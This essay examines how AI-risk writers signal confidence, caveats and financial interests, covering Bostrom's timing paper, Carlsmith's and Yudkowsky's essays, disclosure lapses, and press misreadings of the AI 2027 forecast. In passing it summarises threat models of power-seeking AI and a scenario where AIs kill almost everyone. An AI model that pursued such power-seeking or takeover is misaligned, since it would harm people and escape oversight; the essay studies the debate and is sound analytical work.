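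Bostrom conceded that the prediction was plausible. He said the same thing happened to much of his other work, and that he had no comparative advantage in staying "on message". He suspected that if he tried much harder, he would lose whatever small value his writing had. One reader replied that comparative advantage is an argument for trade, not an excuse for ignoring risks, and that plenty of people around Bostrom would gladly have helped him add a few sentences. This seems right. Bostrom may have good reasons not to write like a press officer, but he would not need publicity skills to add "for people now alive" to a sentence.

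A different reader defended the paper without having read it. They had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what the paper assumed, and thought they had got the right answer within seconds. The reader argued that philosophers analyse assumptions this way all the time, so it would be fairer to say that influencers on Twitter take things out of context and that Bostrom could have foreseen it. Habryka told them to read the paper before criticising his criticism, and repeated his point about unqualified sentences. The reader agreed that this was fair and apologised. They said they had been too quick to conclude that the backlash was unjustified because people on Twitter hadn't mentioned the paper's simplifying assumptions. They still thought the person-affecting view deserved a little weight.

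Both of them had a point. Anyone who looks for the paper's assumptions can find them quickly, as the reader's experiment suggests, but someone who has just seen a striking analogy on social media has no reason to look. An author's reputation can make this worse, and Bostrom's readers, unlike many peer reviewers, knew who had written the paper. One commenter, who went on to argue that the paper was wrong, said he would normally be wary of criticising it because Bostrom was among the earliest and clearest thinkers on AI risk.

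### Which warnings survived

The economics blog Marginal Revolution announced the paper in a post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that consists of the abstract and a line introducing it. The post omits the paper's subtitle, and with it the warning that Bostrom had pointed to in his reply to Habryka. It also omits the explanation of the two perspectives, which comes later in the paper. It still includes the words "from a person-affecting stance" and the remark about arcane considerations.

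How much the surviving phrase, "person-affecting stance", helped would depend on the reader. A philosopher would know that it means the analysis ignores future generations. Somebody else could easily think it means considering how people are affected, which sounds like a reason to trust the conclusion. Readers don't need to know any philosophy to understand the surgery analogy in the sentence before the phrase. The notice has no comments, so we can't tell from it how its readers took the paper.

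The mathematician Olle Häggström repeats far more of the warnings in *Full speed ahead!* He quotes the passage that distinguishes the two perspectives, says Bostrom is "conscious and explicit" about the limitation, and explains "Mundane" and "Existing People" in a footnote. He still describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls its policy recommendations reckless.

Häggström calls the passage "a kind of deniability clause". He imagines Bostrom telling upset readers that these aren't his recommendations, only calculations made to see where the perspective leads. Bostrom's actual reply on LessWrong was quite similar. Häggström answers that an author is responsible for what he chooses to study first. Bostrom published the analysis that favours speed and postponed the one for future generations, and Häggström fears that by the time it appears, a misaligned superintelligence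 may already have destroyed everything.

Häggström also has objections that no caveat about future generations would meet. The paper focuses on well-being and pays little attention to what people want. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Kulveit had similarly complained that the patient in the surgery analogy seems to have no say. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever ought to make it.

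The notice and the critique show two ways a caveat can fail. Marginal Revolution's readers received a conclusion without most of the text that limited it. A caveat in the same sentence as the conclusion would have been copied with it. Häggström read the caveat and passed it on, but he didn't believe it described how Bostrom meant the paper to be used. Several unconditional sentences in the paper gave him reason to doubt it.

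Bostrom could have made both problems smaller by rewriting the abstract's claim about high risks of catastrophe. It might have read:

> If we counted only the interests of people alive today, even a high risk of catastrophe would often be worth accepting. All things considered, I do not endorse that assumption, and giving weight to future generations could favour a much longer delay.

This version is less quotable than the original and would have added about thirty words to the abstract. It states the condition in ordinary language, and readers can see from it where Bostrom stands and in which direction the answer changes without the assumption. An advocate of faster progress could still quote the first sentence alone, but he would have to cut its opening clause to turn it into a recommendation, and anyone who checked would notice the omission. Häggström would probably still have objected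 that Bostrom should have written the other paper first.

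## Whether influential essays follow these norms

Bostrom did not tell readers whether he endorsed his paper's premise until he commented after publication. It is hard to tell whether this is typical, because nobody appears to have published a count of how many essays on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum state a probability, carry an epistemic status or disclose an interest. The EA Forum's explainer, *Epistemic status*, describes epistemic status notes as common there but gives no figure.

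### The nearest thing to a count

Brooks and two colleagues on a fellowship about AI and human reasoning collected every EA Forum post and comment from 2024 and 2025. One of them, Alejandro Botas, took every fourth post in chronological order and had language models score it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as reasoning, evidence and explanation. None of the scores measures whether the author gave a probability or disclosed a conflict of interest, so a post could do both and still score badly for a poor argument.

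Botas compared the scores with karma, the points that readers give posts by voting. More capable models' scores followed karma more closely, which he took as a sign that they were tracking real quality to some extent. He also called karma a flawed stand-in for quality, and the little available evidence supports him. For *Norms and features for the Forum*, an EA Forum user drew 20 high-karma posts at random and guessed that about 30% of high-karma posts have significant reasoning issues, with a 90% interval from 10% to 50%. This is one person's judgement of a small sample, but if it is roughly right, a model that predicted karma perfectly would still score many badly argued posts highly.

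The same user wanted the forum to add a box for epistemic status and another for limitations. By the user's estimate, authors would need two minutes to fill in the first and 30 minutes for the second. Posts with at least 125 karma averaged 2,600 words, which take far longer than two minutes to write, so if authors leave out an epistemic status, lack of time is unlikely to be the reason.

Brooks also gave a language model about a million tokens (words or parts of words) of forum text and asked it to describe the community. The model's report described "performative epistemic humility" as a habit that protects authors from criticism. Klein similarly worried that readers trust self-critical authors too much. But the model didn't count anything, so its report is weaker evidence than even the 20 posts.

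### Two essays and five questions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, both argue that advanced AI could permanently end human control of the future. Carlsmith's long report builds its argument from six premises. Yudkowsky wrote a numbered list of 43 points, most of them reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants". These two texts are hand-picked examples, so they can't show how common any habit is.

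| | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Does he give his own probability? | Yes. About 5% for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070, raised to over 10% in May 2022. | No, though he writes as if disaster is nearly certain on the current path. |
| Does he separate his impression from his considered belief? | Partly. He says that he has "hazily" worked some outside-view doubts into his figures. | Partly. He says he worked the arguments out himself, but not what he believes after weighing other people's views. |
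| Does he state financial or employment interests? | The title page names his employer, Open Philanthropy. | Only in passing, with the words "We (MIRI)". |
| Does he state an aim to persuade? | He states a different aim, which is to help people debate the question productively. | Partly. He says he wants to contradict false beliefs that people would survive. |
| Where does a reader find this? | The probability is in the abstract. The doubts are in the final main section. | In the preamble, in a few of the later items and in the comments. |

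Carlsmith does best on stated confidence. He assigns a probability to each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and warns readers about the method. For example, people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises can make its conclusion seem less likely. Six premises at 90% each give the conclusion a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%, while merging them into three at 90% each gives about 73%. Carlsmith added an appendix with fewer premises, partly to guard against this.

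His 5% is harder to classify. He says he tried to allow for two doubts. The first is that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong. Under the definitions used here, that base rate can form part of an independent impression. The second is that the people he talks to most about AI risk, including his friends and colleagues, mostly worry about it already. Lowering his figure to remove their influence would move it towards his independent impression, while lowering it because the sceptics he seldom meets probably have a point would move it towards a considered belief.

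Carlsmith doesn't say which, or how large the adjustment was. A reader who thinks alignment researchers live in a bubble may lower the 5% again for the same reason, much as a reader of Ruth's 20% could count the experts twice. One more sentence giving the figure before the adjustment would have prevented this, although Carlsmith may not have known that figure, and he acknowledged that the correction was difficult.

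Someone who reads only the abstract will see the 5% and the words "rough subjective credences", but not Carlsmith's remark about his friends, which comes in a section that starts on page 47. The update to more than 10% is much easier to find, because Carlsmith put it beside the old number in the abstract, in the introduction and at the start of the section on probabilities.

It can also be hard to tell what the number refers to. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's EA Forum post announcing the work, treated the chance that all six premises are true as roughly equal to the chance of any existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI. A commenter pointed this out. The report says that the first figure is only a lower bound on the second, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. The post also said that the draft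 gave Carlsmith's personal views and not those of Open Philanthropy. That disclaimer is useful from an employee of a large funder, although it doesn't remove the employer's interest in the question.

### What Yudkowsky told his commenters

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This is the standard he would settle for, though a careless reader could take it for a forecast. He thinks the world is not on course to meet that standard. A reader can infer that he puts the chance of disaster far higher, but would have to guess how much higher. That estimate would also apply only if someone builds such a system by anything like current methods.

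Yudkowsky is more forthcoming about where his views come from. In item 39 he says he worked everything out with "the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that he started from nothing, which amounts to claiming that the list is his independent impression. After a commenter doubted that this fitted his own account of his youth, he changed it to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs" and named five writers, among them Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge, who could be counted as having told him that the subject was important. The correction helps anyone counting opinions, since other people inspired by the same writers are not entirely independent of him, but it appears in only one of more than 700 comments.

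In item 41, Yudkowsky says that some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". Muehlhauser would want to know which parts. A general admission covering 43 items doesn't help a critic decide which ones to examine, as she could if she knew, for example, that Yudkowsky was surest of item 3 and least sure of item 34.

Yudkowsky is unusually open about withholding one part of his thinking. He argues that the first people with a safe and powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, but he says he wouldn't recommend this. All the pivotal acts he knows of are too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss, so he picked an example that he can truthfully deny advocating. Readers don't learn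 what he has in mind, but they know that he is withholding it and why, which is much more than they got from most of the silent authors whom Leahy and Alfour criticised.

Yudkowsky also explained his tone in the comments. When a reader called the post's insults counterproductive, he replied that he had spent years being more polite, and that people had nodded along and gone on with their lives. He expected the harsher approach to fail too, but wanted to try something different. Another commenter said it had already changed decisions in their life. So the tone was partly meant to get people to act, and someone who read only the post would have had to infer this from the tone itself.

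Yudkowsky says little in the post about his own interests. He mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded, only once, while describing research that failed. Elsewhere he says that a billion dollars given to the field would mostly produce noise, and that funders can't tell good work from bad unless he stands over their shoulders. A newcomer reading these claims should know that he worked for a research group that also relied on donations. This isn't evidence that he was insincere, and regular readers of LessWrong already knew who he was. But people forwarded the post far beyond LessWrong, and one sentence would have been enough to tell those readers about his connection to MIRI.

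Critics in the comments got both Bostrom and Yudkowsky to say things that belonged in the text. People who read only a quotation or a downloaded copy won't see those replies.

### Where authors put their interests

*Summary: Existential risk from power-seeking AI by Joseph Carlsmith*, a blogger's summary of Carlsmith's report, includes a simple disclosure. Under the words "Conflict of interest", the blogger says they have received grants from Open Philanthropy, including for work on the blog. They add that Carlsmith gave feedback on the piece at the blogger's request, but that Open Philanthropy had no direct input. The disclosure comes straight after the opening description of the problem, so readers see it before the argument.

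Three better-known cases went less smoothly, in different ways.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027, and that companies would spend enormous sums on chips and power stations to build it. He had recently founded an investment firm focused on the same technology. The page about him on the essays' website named the firm's main backers, and he discussed the firm on a popular podcast the week the series came out. But each chapter has its own page, so a reader who followed a link to one could finish it without learning that Aschenbrenner stood to profit if investors came to share his view. He may still have been completely sincere, since someone who believed every word of the series would have a good reason to start such a firm.

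Holden Karnofsky's ties to AI companies changed after he first disclosed them. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, the grant page disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The siblings later helped found Anthropic, where Daniela became president. Karnofsky later wrote widely read essays about how AI companies should behave, and in some of them he told readers that his wife worked at Anthropic and owned shares in it. He joined the company in 2025. He disclosed his ties early and repeatedly, which is about all an author can do to follow the norm. But the notes in his older essays describe his position when he wrote them, so a reader who finds one today will underestimate his connection to Anthropic.

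The third case involved a benchmark instead of an essay. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved almost none. Epoch then revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January, people on LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was funding them. They also learned that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

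This was the most serious of the three because the people who most needed the information couldn't have found it. A mathematician deciding in the summer whether to write a problem couldn't have used an acknowledgement added in December. It also shows that authors can agree to terms that prevent them from following the norm, so an author whose funder asks for secrecy has to object before taking the money.

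A disclosure rule also needs a limit, because almost anything in a person's past could affect her judgement. Someone who has only worked for non-profits may misjudge how companies behave, for instance, but if she has to declare that, it's hard to see what she could leave out. A long list would also make the important items harder to notice. Limiting the rule to current stakes that bear on the piece seems sensible, and it would have covered Aschenbrenner's firm, Karnofsky's marriage and Epoch's contract.

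The forums can enforce such a rule. Both LessWrong and the EA Forum have recently started to require authors to mark text written by language models. When some EA Forum users objected that a notice at the top wastes the most valuable line of an essay, others replied that without it readers might get halfway through before finding out. The same reasoning applies to disclosing financial interests at the top.

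### Fields that people have counted

Newspapers are a useful comparison because they have labelled opinion for much longer than forum authors have labelled anything. In *Reporters' Lab study finds poor labeling on news sites*, Iannucci and Adair (2017) describe a study in which Duke University students examined 1,225 articles, taking five from each of five sections at each of 25 local newspapers and 24 national news and opinion websites. The students recorded whether each article had a label, the label's wording and position, and whether the page defined it. They counted only labels that gave the type of article, such as "analysis" or "review", and not section names such as "sports".

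Only 20 of the 49 organisations labelled any articles by type, and 16 of those 20 did so only in their opinion sections. Labels were somewhat more common at local papers (12 of 25) than at national sites (8 of 24). No organisation labelled its articles well in every section.

These results are worse than they first appear, because an organisation passed if just one of its 25 articles had a label. The 20 that passed could have had only 20 labelled articles between them, less than 2% of the total. The true share was surely higher, but the published summary doesn't give it. A similar count of alignment authors who had ever used an epistemic status would be weak evidence about a typical essay.

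Most of the labels were in the opinion section, where readers already had a clue about what they were reading. Labels were least common where readers could most easily mistake an analysis or a review for a news report. Alignment authors might similarly write "rough thoughts" above posts that are obviously rough and leave the polished essays that outsiders read unlabeled. This is a guess, but an audit could test it.

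In an interview with the American Press Institute, Iannucci named the Washington Post as the best of the group. It used four labels (opinion, analysis, perspective and review) and showed a definition when readers moved the cursor over one. It left news reports unlabelled, on the theory that no label meant news, but the students found this confusing. Alignment writing has the same problem. If one author labels her impressions and another labels nothing, readers can't tell whether the unlabelled number is a considered belief or its author doesn't know the convention. Iannucci also wanted labels to appear wherever an outlet promotes an article on social media, since most readers arrive that way. Marginal Revolution's notice of Bostrom's paper, which left out the subtitle, is an example of the problem she described.

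The results are very different for academic papers when the signal is hedging, meaning the use of words that express uncertainty. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges in articles from a range of journals, and reports them in nearly all articles in most fields. The two exceptions were the journals *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, perhaps because formal mathematical results don't need hedges. This doesn't contradict Muehlhauser's complaint that scientists say little about their confidence in particular claims, because a paper with "may" in it somewhere would count as hedged even if the author never said which of her conclusions was shaky. Nearly every alignment essay would probably pass by that measure too.

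### What a proper audit would need

An audit first needs a rule for choosing essays. Karma alone is a poor measure of influence because some of the most influential pieces, including Aschenbrenner's, first appeared on their authors' own websites. An auditor could draw one random sample from the forums and compile a separate list of outside essays by a rule fixed in advance, such as citations in policy documents. The LessWrong part of the sample could come from *lesswrong 260509*, a public dataset of the site's posts and comments. The auditor should leave out announcements, questions and fiction, which don't make the kind of claim that the norms cover.

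The sample also has to be large enough. If half of all essays state a probability, an estimate of that share from a random sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 100 essays the margin falls to about 10 points, and with 400 to about five. An auditor who wants to compare forum posts with outside essays, or 2021 with 2026, needs a large enough sample of each.

She would also have to choose which version of each text to judge, because Carlsmith changed his estimate a year after publication and Epoch added its acknowledgement after about six weeks. It would be reasonable to judge the version online a week after publication and record later corrections separately. Comments should have their own column, because otherwise Yudkowsky and Bostrom would get the same credit as authors who put the information in the text.

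Defining compliance is the hardest part. A numerical probability in the abstract is easy to code. It is harder to decide whether "Casual" states the author's confidence, or whether an employer's name on the title page discloses an interest if the author doesn't say why it matters. Coders would also disagree about Carlsmith's mixed 5%. He says openly that it mixes two things, which arguably satisfies Aird's rule about being clear, but readers can't separate them.

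To measure compliance with the norm on disclosing interests, the auditor also needs to know which authors had something to disclose. Suppose 10 of 100 essays contain a disclosure. The compliance rate is 10% if all 100 authors had a relevant stake, but 25% if only 40 did. An essay with no disclosure looks the same whether its author has no stake or is concealing one, so coders would have to look up employers, funders and investments. Public records would reveal some of these, but few marriages or private shareholdings. Strategic aims are even harder to check. Coders can count the authors who admit to one but can't find out how many others had one, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate for that norm.

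Because so many of these decisions are matters of judgement, two people should code each essay without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement between them can be misleading when disclosures are rare. Imagine that each coder finds a disclosure in 10 of 100 essays, but they agree on only five of them. They also agree about the 85 essays in which neither found one, so they agree 90% of the time, which sounds excellent. Two coders who each picked 10 essays at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is

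(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. A kappa that low would tell the auditor to rewrite her definitions before coding the rest. The published account of the Duke count gives no such figure, so we don't know how often two students would have recorded the same label.

Leaving all this to software would be risky. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) compared automatic text detectors with human coders in a study of how users of Voat, a rival to the forum site Reddit, discussed Reddit's actions against some of its communities. A broad detector for any relevant discussion found 97% of it. A narrow detector for direct statements about moving between the sites found only 13% of the real cases, and only 20% of the passages it flagged were correct.

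Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts contained a conflict-of-interest statement. A detector for these statements that performed like the narrow one would flag about 65 posts, of which only 13 would contain a statement. One that performed like the broad detector would flag about 177 posts, including 97 of the 100 with statements, and two people could read those 177 in a few days. Language models may well do better than these detectors, but an auditor would have to check them against human coders before relying on them. Botas suggested a similar test for his own scores, in which philosophers would grade the same posts by the same rubrics.

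## How readers took the caveats in AI 2027

Even a perfect audit would show only how authors label their claims. The best record of what readers do with those labels comes from *AI 2027*. Its authors drew most of the distinctions described above, it reached far more people than an ordinary forum post, and they later listed what newspapers had got wrong.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding at the leading American company in early 2027 and improve themselves into a superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario has one ending in which the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 and another in which the company slows down and humanity narrowly survives. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that with only one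 ending, people might have thought the team more confident than it was. The project reported that almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

### Four ways to give a date

Someone who forecasts when an event will happen spreads probability over many years, and can sum up the result in several ways. Imagine a forecaster with these beliefs about some milestone:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
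|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 41% |

Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is in 2030, because her cumulative probability is 48% at the end of 2029 and 54% a year later. Both describe her forecast accurately, but she thinks there is an 82% chance that the milestone won't arrive in 2027. The mode usually comes before the median in forecasts like this, because a technology can arrive decades late but can't arrive before today.

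A model's output is a third kind of date, and the same model can give two different dates depending on how the forecaster runs it. She can enter her median guess for every input, or she can run the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from her ranges and take the median result. Suppose the work has two independent stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so the first method gives a total of four years. But of the nine equally likely combinations, four take four years or less and five take at least ten, so the second method gives ten years.

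The AI Futures Project's all-things-considered forecast is close to what Aird calls an all-things-considered belief, although the project talks more about faults and gaps in its models than about other people's opinions.

All of these came apart in *AI 2027*. In a research supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. They built two models. The first extended a trend, measured by the non-profit METR, in how long a task AI systems can complete. The second started from a test of AI research skills and estimated how long it would take to close the gaps between that test and real work. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own figures. These were the medians:

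| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-length model | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Test-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's own median was two years later than the slower of his models, because he thought the framework might be poor or miss something and because other methods seemed to give later dates. His 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, FutureSearch moved its date about a year later because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or the leading companies might suffer setbacks.

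Kokotajlo isn't in the table, but the scenario followed his views more than anyone else's. His median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, partly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work, but he still considered 2027 the most likely single year.

### Where the authors said so

Kokotajlo mentioned his change of mind in footnote 1, a short forum post, a tweet or two and an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose. The plainest statement was in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario to make it more engaging. The post answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and explained that Kokotajlo's median was now 2028.

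AI 2027's website had expandable boxes explaining why the authors' uncertainty grew after 2026. Below the foreword, the authors called predicting superhuman AI in 2027 an impossible task. The median forecasts were in the supplement.

At least one caveat about AI 2027 could have made readers more confident in its forecast. On AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team explained that its role-playing exercise starts in April 2027 of the story because that is the last period "anywhere close to a robust prediction". This warns readers not to trust the later events too much, but it could also suggest that the earlier ones are close to robust. By April 2027 the story already has a superhuman coder, which some of the authors gave only about a 20% chance of existing by the end of that year.

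The graph the team circulated most widely showed the output of the test-and-gaps model, not the team's final views. Lifland said they chose it because it was close to those views and they hadn't had time to draw a graph of the views themselves. He accepted that this was perhaps a mistake, since it made the team appear to expect faster progress than it did.

Some readers noticed the distinctions anyway. *Comments on AI 2027*, a critical post on LessWrong, listed the medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. *Thoughts on AI 2027* said that nobody associated with the project, except perhaps Jurkovic, expected events to go as fast as depicted. A commenter who seems to have been Jurkovic replied that he didn't either. Lifland also recalled that a YouTuber with a large general audience had joked about how many caveats there were.

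### What the newspapers reported

In December 2025 the project released a new forecasting model with its own website, and several newspapers and magazines reported that the authors had postponed the end of the world. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The AI Futures Project sorted the mistakes it found in this coverage into three groups:

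| Mistake | Outlets named | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror | Added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword |
| Comparing the old mode with a new median or a new model output | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror | Published old and new forecasts together, with definitions |
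| Taking the new website's default settings, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's view | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror | Made Kokotajlo's settings the default |

The second mistake can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't. If one article gives the imaginary forecaster's date as 2027 and another, a year later, gives it as 2030, readers will think she has added three years, when she may not have changed her mind.

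The authors had changed their minds, but by less than some comparisons suggested. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing his new median with the old mode of 2027 adds another year to the apparent change. Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them.

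The project called this a mistake but a "tricky" one, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modes very prominently. A reporter who wanted to compare medians with medians, or modes with modes, would have had to search for the numbers. The mistake came more from a gap in what the project had published than from reporters failing to read it.

Their complaint about the third mistake was more justified, because an explanation at the top left of the new website clearly said that the displayed dates used Lifland's settings. Lifland guessed that people attributed the dates to Kokotajlo because he is better known. The mix-up mattered because Lifland's median for AGI was then about four years later than Kokotajlo's.

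This list doesn't show how often articles misreported the forecasts, because the project named these ones for being wrong, in its view, and didn't say how many others reported the forecasts correctly. It is also the project's own account of its critics and reporters. But the outlets include some of the best-known newspapers in Britain and America, and most of their readers probably didn't read footnote 1.

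### Why the title kept 2027

2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began in 2024. By the time he changed it, they had worked on the project for over a year and had a nearly finished draft. Kokotajlo said they had considered shifting the story by a year, but that this would have taken a lot of time without really changing the implications. He hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it. Astral Codex Ten wrote that 2027 was still his mode and would be "annoying to change".

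The critic in *Comments on AI 2027* found the title very odd because, by the authors' own medians, events would probably discredit their warning just before it was needed. Lifland replied that all the scenario's authors had a mode of roughly 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Each gave at least a 20% chance of one by then, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. Lifland thought this made 2027 about as justified a choice as 2028, but he sympathised with the worry about credibility and said perhaps they should have lengthened the story.

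In a later forum discussion, another reader said that choosing the mode still felt a bit disingenuous. Lifland answered that a mode was fine if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were transparent about it. He added that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's, but hadn't really considered it because 2027 seemed plausible enough and Kokotajlo was leading the project. Another commenter had just made the point that it was important to tell people things could get crazy very soon. Lifland thought he had also given this some weight, but wasn't sure it had affected the decision. He said that how well the scenario would spread wasn't an explicit consideration.

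By the definition used here, wanting to convey that things could move very soon is a strategic aim, if a weak one. *AI 2027* addresses a related question in footnote 4, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. The authors wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that "we emphatically are not doing this". This was surely true, since they hoped the story wouldn't happen. But the footnote doesn't cover picking an early date as a warning.

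On its about page, the AI Futures Project said it hoped to "spark a broad conversation" about how to steer towards a good future. It also disclosed there that one author had founded an AI safety advocacy group and that its chief operating officer helps to manage an AI venture fund. This was better disclosure than most of the essays discussed earlier offered. But the page did not mention that, if Lifland's recollection is right, the wish to alert people may have made the team slightly happier to leave the date unchanged.

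### The charge that the presentation misled

The most detailed critic was titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the code of the timelines forecast. He had been happy to wait for the predictions to fail until he saw how widely the scenario was spreading. He thought the scenario might have succeeded because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous, but he argued that the research was not rigorous.

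His main example was a growth curve to which Lifland had given a 45% weight. On this curve, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

AI systems could therefore complete tasks of unlimited length by about the end of 2028, however short the tasks they started with. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's median moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still in mid-2026.

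Lifland expects a curve of this general kind because he thinks AI will eventually do better than people at tasks of every length, in which case the measure has to become infinite at some point. But he told AXRP that the curve's shape is very hard to set, and that this may be one of the method's biggest limitations. A reader who saw only the graph would have thought the data determined the answer, when much of the answer came from Lifland's judgement about the shape.

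Several people on LessWrong argued about what the graphs were for. One commenter said that when forecasters with a good record find functions to fit their intuitions, the result is a completely different kind of evidence from simply extending a trend. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation built the website, thought the authors had started from broad arguments about AI and then used the models to check that their story didn't contradict reasonable assumptions. Kokotajlo called this somewhat accurate, but thought it undersold the research. He said the team had worked on the story and the models in parallel, and that he would have rewritten the story if the models had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland has since said that the timelines supplement mainly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the dates in the story would have taken so much work.

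The authors conceded a good deal to titotal. They paid him $500 under a scheme that rewards people for finding errors, dropped one of their arguments, and agreed that a graph they had tweeted didn't closely represent what the model typically produced. But they still thought their forecast was the best available, and said that publishing a flawed model lets others see where the dates come from and improve the model. The critique supports that last point, since titotal could find the problems only because the code was public.

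They were slower to say prominently how much the forecast relied on judgement. Lifland first thought this was obvious for any AGI forecast. He then hesitated to add a disclaimer because it might convince people outside the forums that the forecast was useless, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic's page gained a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The hesitation is understandable, but the chance that a disclaimer would change readers' minds was a strong reason to include one.

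Another critic said that more disclaimers wouldn't help. They thought *AI 2027* already had enough, but that its footnotes, statistics, long supplements and even typography contradicted them by making it look like serious academic work. The critic suggested describing it as a best guess that used mathematics to combine "our arbitrary intuitions". Lifland found this pretty reasonable apart from the word "arbitrary". He said he had to write for several audiences at once, and that many people had taken the forecast too seriously while many others hadn't taken it seriously enough.

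The errors in the model also affected the authors' own views. In May 2025 Lifland's revisions moved the medians of his two models from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The team later disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development before a superhuman coder arrived. In one example, the code used a speed-up of about 3.1 times where the authors had intended 1.9. Correcting the bug moved the model's median by about nine months. Lifland had allowed for mistakes he couldn't name when he chose 2030 over the model's late 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more right. Readers who remembered the graph but missed the table came away with the model's forecast, which he now considers the worse of the two.

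### Careless readers or a misleading title

One explanation is that readers ignore caveats, so their placement hardly matters. The best evidence for this is the mistake about the default settings. Four outlets attributed the dates to the wrong man, even though the new website had no year in its name and the label was beside the dates. But the forum critics easily found and compared the medians. Unlike a reporter on a deadline, they were used to reading forecasts, had time to look, and wanted to argue about the details.

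The other explanation is that the authors set the message themselves by choosing that title. When people shared the scenario, they passed on "2027" but not footnote 1. The first of the three press mistakes is the one a reader would expect from the title. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to a stronger focus on dates than the team had anticipated, although he thought many people had also moved in the right direction by realising that AGI could come soon.

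The title explains the press coverage better than general carelessness does, though it can't explain the mix-up over settings. In all three cases, reporters took the most visible number and attached it to the most visible person. If that is how the errors arose, changing the default settings will probably help more than adding a paragraph to the foreword, because it changes what a hurried reader sees first. The title's effect remains a guess, since nobody released the same story under a different name. A story that dates each event to the month might have looked like a confident prediction under any title, and only experiments that vary the label can separate the two causes.

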